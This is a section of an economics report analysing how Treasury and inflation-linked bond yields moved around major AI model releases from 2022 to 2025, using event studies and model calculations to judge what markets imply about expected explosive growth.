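
### How yields moved around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi measured how bonds responded to major new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Their evidence is valuable here because it concerns news about AI itself and so needs no extrapolation from ordinary growth.

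Long-term yields fell around these release dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some investors may have learned about the models early, since outsiders often see them before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its public release.

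Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi divided the dates using forecasts from the website Metaculus. Its users' median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only around the 17.

With so few events, ordinary statistical tests can mislead, and the researchers used three methods that remain valid in small samples:

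- They drew random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and checked how often yields moved as much around the random dates as around the real ones.
- They kept the release dates fixed and slid the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, but it meant leaving out releases after 7 July 2025.
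- They ranked the releases by the change in yields and by the change in the Metaculus forecast, and checked whether the two rankings matched.

The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases were unrelated to yields. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted these probabilities to account for testing many bonds.

| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
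|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates | Forecast moved closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | Forecast moved closer | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Matching ranks | All | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is good for the shorter window and mostly weak for the longer one, which could be because a longer window takes in more unrelated news. But the match between the rankings almost disappears over the longer window, and a sceptic could fairly suspect that the original pattern was partly luck.

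The result does hold up under several other checks. The fall in yields around 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude, could have reflected the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days earlier, which sent investors rushing into safe bonds. But leaving out any single date made little difference. With two or three dates left out, yields still fell around the rest of the 17 releases, although for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The fall in long-bond yields was also unusually large compared with changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and government bond auctions.

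A harder problem is that the windows around the releases overlap, because 16 of the 30 releases came in 2025. Each window covers 61 trading days, with 30 on either side of the release, so an average trading day that year fell inside almost four windows. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it does so reliably only if yields respond in much the same way to every release.

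### Three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch avoided most of the overlap by counting only the day before each release, the day itself and the day after. They studied 26 releases up to September 2025, using nearly the same list. After checking Google's records, they moved one of its releases from January 2025 to December 2024. They added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate, each based on the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead.

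All four estimates of the natural rate fell around AI news, by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total, and one or two dates don't account for the decline. Over the whole period, they rose 0.96 to 1.47 points from their lowest levels. AI releases therefore can't explain the rise in the natural rate, unless investors absorbed the news on other days.

The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell much more, by an average of 1.29 hundredths of a percentage point on the 75 days inside the windows, or almost a full percentage point in total. On the other 1,356 days since the start of 2020, it rose by a total of about 2.6 points. The fall during the windows is only borderline statistically significant, but it's large for 75 days.

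Much of that fall was in near-term yields. The yield that the same bonds imply for years six to ten fell by about 0.6 points, so the yield for the first five years must have fallen by roughly twice as much. Andrews and Farboodi also found that, around the 17 encouraging releases, inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities. If investors were only revising their views about growth in the 2030s and 2040s, we would expect yields for those more distant years to change most.

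Yields fell around Federal Reserve meetings as well as around AI news. Between 2020 and September 2025, the ten-year inflation-linked yield fell by a total of about 1.2 percentage points in the three-day windows around those meetings.

Christensen and Rudebusch think that long windows risk mixing AI news with everything else that moves bonds, and that investors with money at stake should react quickly. However, three-day windows miss any fall that begins two weeks before a release. Yields fell in both studies, and because their methods have opposite weaknesses, the direction is more believable than it would be from either study alone. But the studies share most of their dates, so they don't independently confirm each other.

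### What the falls imply about growth

In the standard model, news that makes explosive growth more likely should raise yields, but only slightly each time. If an AI release raised the chance of a boom within 30 years from 20 to 21 percent, the 30-year yield would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points, which is too little to detect for a single release. Thirty such releases, though, would raise the chance to 50 percent and the yield by about 1.6 percentage points. The event studies should have found at least a hint of a rise that large, but they found that yields fell.

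Andrews and Farboodi calculate what investors would have had to learn for the standard model to produce those falls. If the whole effect came from expected consumption growth, the average release lowered that expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming γ is 2. If γ is 0.5, the same fall in yields implies a fall in expected growth four times as large.

| γ | Implied fall in expected annual growth per release | Total over 30 releases |
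|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.196 points | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 0.098 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 0.049 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 0.020 points | 0.6 points |

The totals assume that every fall was permanent and that none was counted twice. Even allowing for that, the first row seems implausible. Consumption normally grows by about 2 percent a year, but investors would now have to expect it to shrink by almost 4 percent a year in the long run. The average slope from Chow and colleagues' regressions, 0.53, gives nearly the same result, so anyone who trusts that slope should doubt that lower expected growth alone caused the falls in yields.

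Another possible solution to the same calculation, which doesn't depend on γ, is that investors came to think extinction or unlimited abundance was less likely. Their estimate of the yearly chance would have to fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points over all 30. It would therefore have to start at 2.9% or higher, which would have accounted for more than the entire 30-year real yield in November 2022.

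Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence of another change. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally worthless after either extreme outcome, so a change in the chance of either outcome should not affect their relative price. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

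Several of the models in which AI lowers safe rates while output grows rapidly could explain the falls in yields without any loss of growth. The data provide some evidence against one of these explanations, safer government debt. If AI news had made investors less worried about an American default, the price of insurance against one should have dropped around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. Corporate bond yields also fell along with Treasury yields. If only the government had become safer, the gap between them might have widened around the encouraging releases, but it did not. Better government finances could also lower yields by reducing expected inflation, however, and the price of default insurance would not reflect that.

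None of these explanations easily accounts for the 13 disappointing releases, after which yields should have risen but didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. These increases come almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because by the autumn of 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

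The effect on yields may also depend on who controls the model. Daniel Björkegren (2026) built on an earlier version of the same study and compared closed models, which only the company can run, with open ones that anyone can download. As Andrews and Farboodi report, he found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. This would fit the theory that safe rates fall when investors expect a few owners to receive most of the gains, since open models might spread them more widely. But most of the major open models in these years came from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so investors may have been reacting to competition rather than openness. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by those two companies to their own sample, yields still fell around the encouraging releases, but the evidence was weaker.

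AI news seems to move yields on safe bonds, which is a reason to think investors take large economic effects seriously. It's much less clear which effects they expect. Yields fell when the news arrived, and anyone who cites rising yields as a sign that markets are starting to expect explosive growth has to explain why.

### Ordinary swings in yields

FRED's monthly averages give a sense of how large AI's effect would have to be before anyone could see it in the level of yields. In the calendar years 2011 to 2025, the 30-year real yield typically rose or fell by about 0.5 percentage points between one December and the next. It rose by 1.8 points in 2022, after being up 2.1 points at its October peak. It also rose by 1.3 points in 2013 and fell by 1.1 points in 2011.

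The table compares these movements with the standard model's predictions. In the rows where explosive growth is possible, it would begin in year 10 and raise growth from 2 to 30 percent a year. In the last row, growth is instead 5 percent a year for the next ten years and then returns to 2 percent.

| What investors believe | Rise in 30-year yield, slope of 1 | Rise with a slope of 0.53 | Years out of 15 with a move as large as the first figure |
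|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth is certain | 18.7 points | 9.9 points | 0 |
| 90% chance | 7.6 points | 6.4 points | 0 |
| 50% chance | 2.3 points | 2.1 points | 0 |
| 20% chance | 0.74 points | 0.70 points | 4 |
| 10% chance | 0.35 points | 0.33 points | 11 |
| 5% growth for ten years | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 3 |

Bond yields would clearly rise if investors were nearly certain of explosive growth, but a 10 or 20 percent chance of it would be hard to detect, because its effect would be no larger than the moves yields regularly make for other reasons. Expectations of a moderate boom would be just as hard to recognise, even though ten years of 5 percent growth would leave people about a third richer than ten years of 2 percent growth.

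This supports Halperin's view that interest rates could reveal growth of 10 percent or more, but would hardly reveal growth of 5 percent. He thinks AI could plausibly bring a growth surge like that of the late 1990s over the next few years, and full automation could bring much faster growth later. In his view, current yields are evidence against that faster growth arriving in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty.

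The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent in early December 2026. It was higher during the last technology boom, reaching 4.40 percent in January 2000, according to Commodities Chart. Inflation-linked bonds were still new in 2000, and investors may have demanded extra yield because the bonds were hard to trade. Real rates also fell for two decades afterwards for reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, a yield of 2.91 percent does not prove that investors expect an unprecedented boom.

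A 50 percent chance of explosive growth is a borderline case. A sudden 2.3-point rise in yields would stand out, although yields rose by nearly that much in 2022. A gradual rise might be missed because a slow fall from other causes could offset it. The 30-year real yield fell by 2.6 points between February 2010 and November 2021, and another fall like that could have hidden the whole effect.

### The yield without AI

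To estimate the probability of explosive growth from today's yield, we would need to know what the yield would be if nobody thought such growth was possible, which we can't observe. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the normal yield we assume. We use the 3.28 percent yield of 2 December 2026, attribute everything above the assumed normal yield to possible explosive growth, and treat the bond as a single payment in 30 years.

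| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Chance of an explosion needed to reach 3.28% |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | About 8% |
| 2.5% | About 21% |
| 2.0% | About 32% |
| 1.0% | About 50% |

These are the lowest probabilities that would account for the yield, because they assume an explosion would raise it as much as the ceiling allows. All four normal yields are plausible. The 30-year real yield averaged about 1 percent in the late 2010s, but governments have borrowed a great deal since then. If the normal yield is now above 3.28 percent, the chance of an explosion could be zero. In models where AI lowers safe rates, the chance could also be higher than the table shows.

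In the standard model, the uncertainty about the normal yield is far too small to hide near-certain explosive growth. If investors gave such growth a 90 percent chance, the normal 30-year real yield would have to be about −4.3 percent with a slope of 1, or about −3.1 percent with a slope of 0.53. The lowest monthly average since 2010 was −0.44 percent, in November 2021.

However, if the slope is unusually small, yields could hide even a boom that everyone was certain would come. With a slope of 0.19, the lowest of Chow and colleagues' estimates, a boom that everyone knew would begin in ten years would add only about 3.5 percentage points to the 30-year yield. The normal yield would then have to be about −0.3 percent, roughly where yields were in 2021. That would require every other force that has pushed up real rates since then to have disappeared, which is unlikely but not absurd.

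A boom expected sooner would be easier to see in bond yields. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30 percent immediately, the same small slope would add 5.3 percentage points to both the 10-year and the 30-year yield. If the yields of 2 December already included that increase, they would have been −2.4 percent at ten years and −2.0 percent at thirty without it, well below even the lows of 2021.
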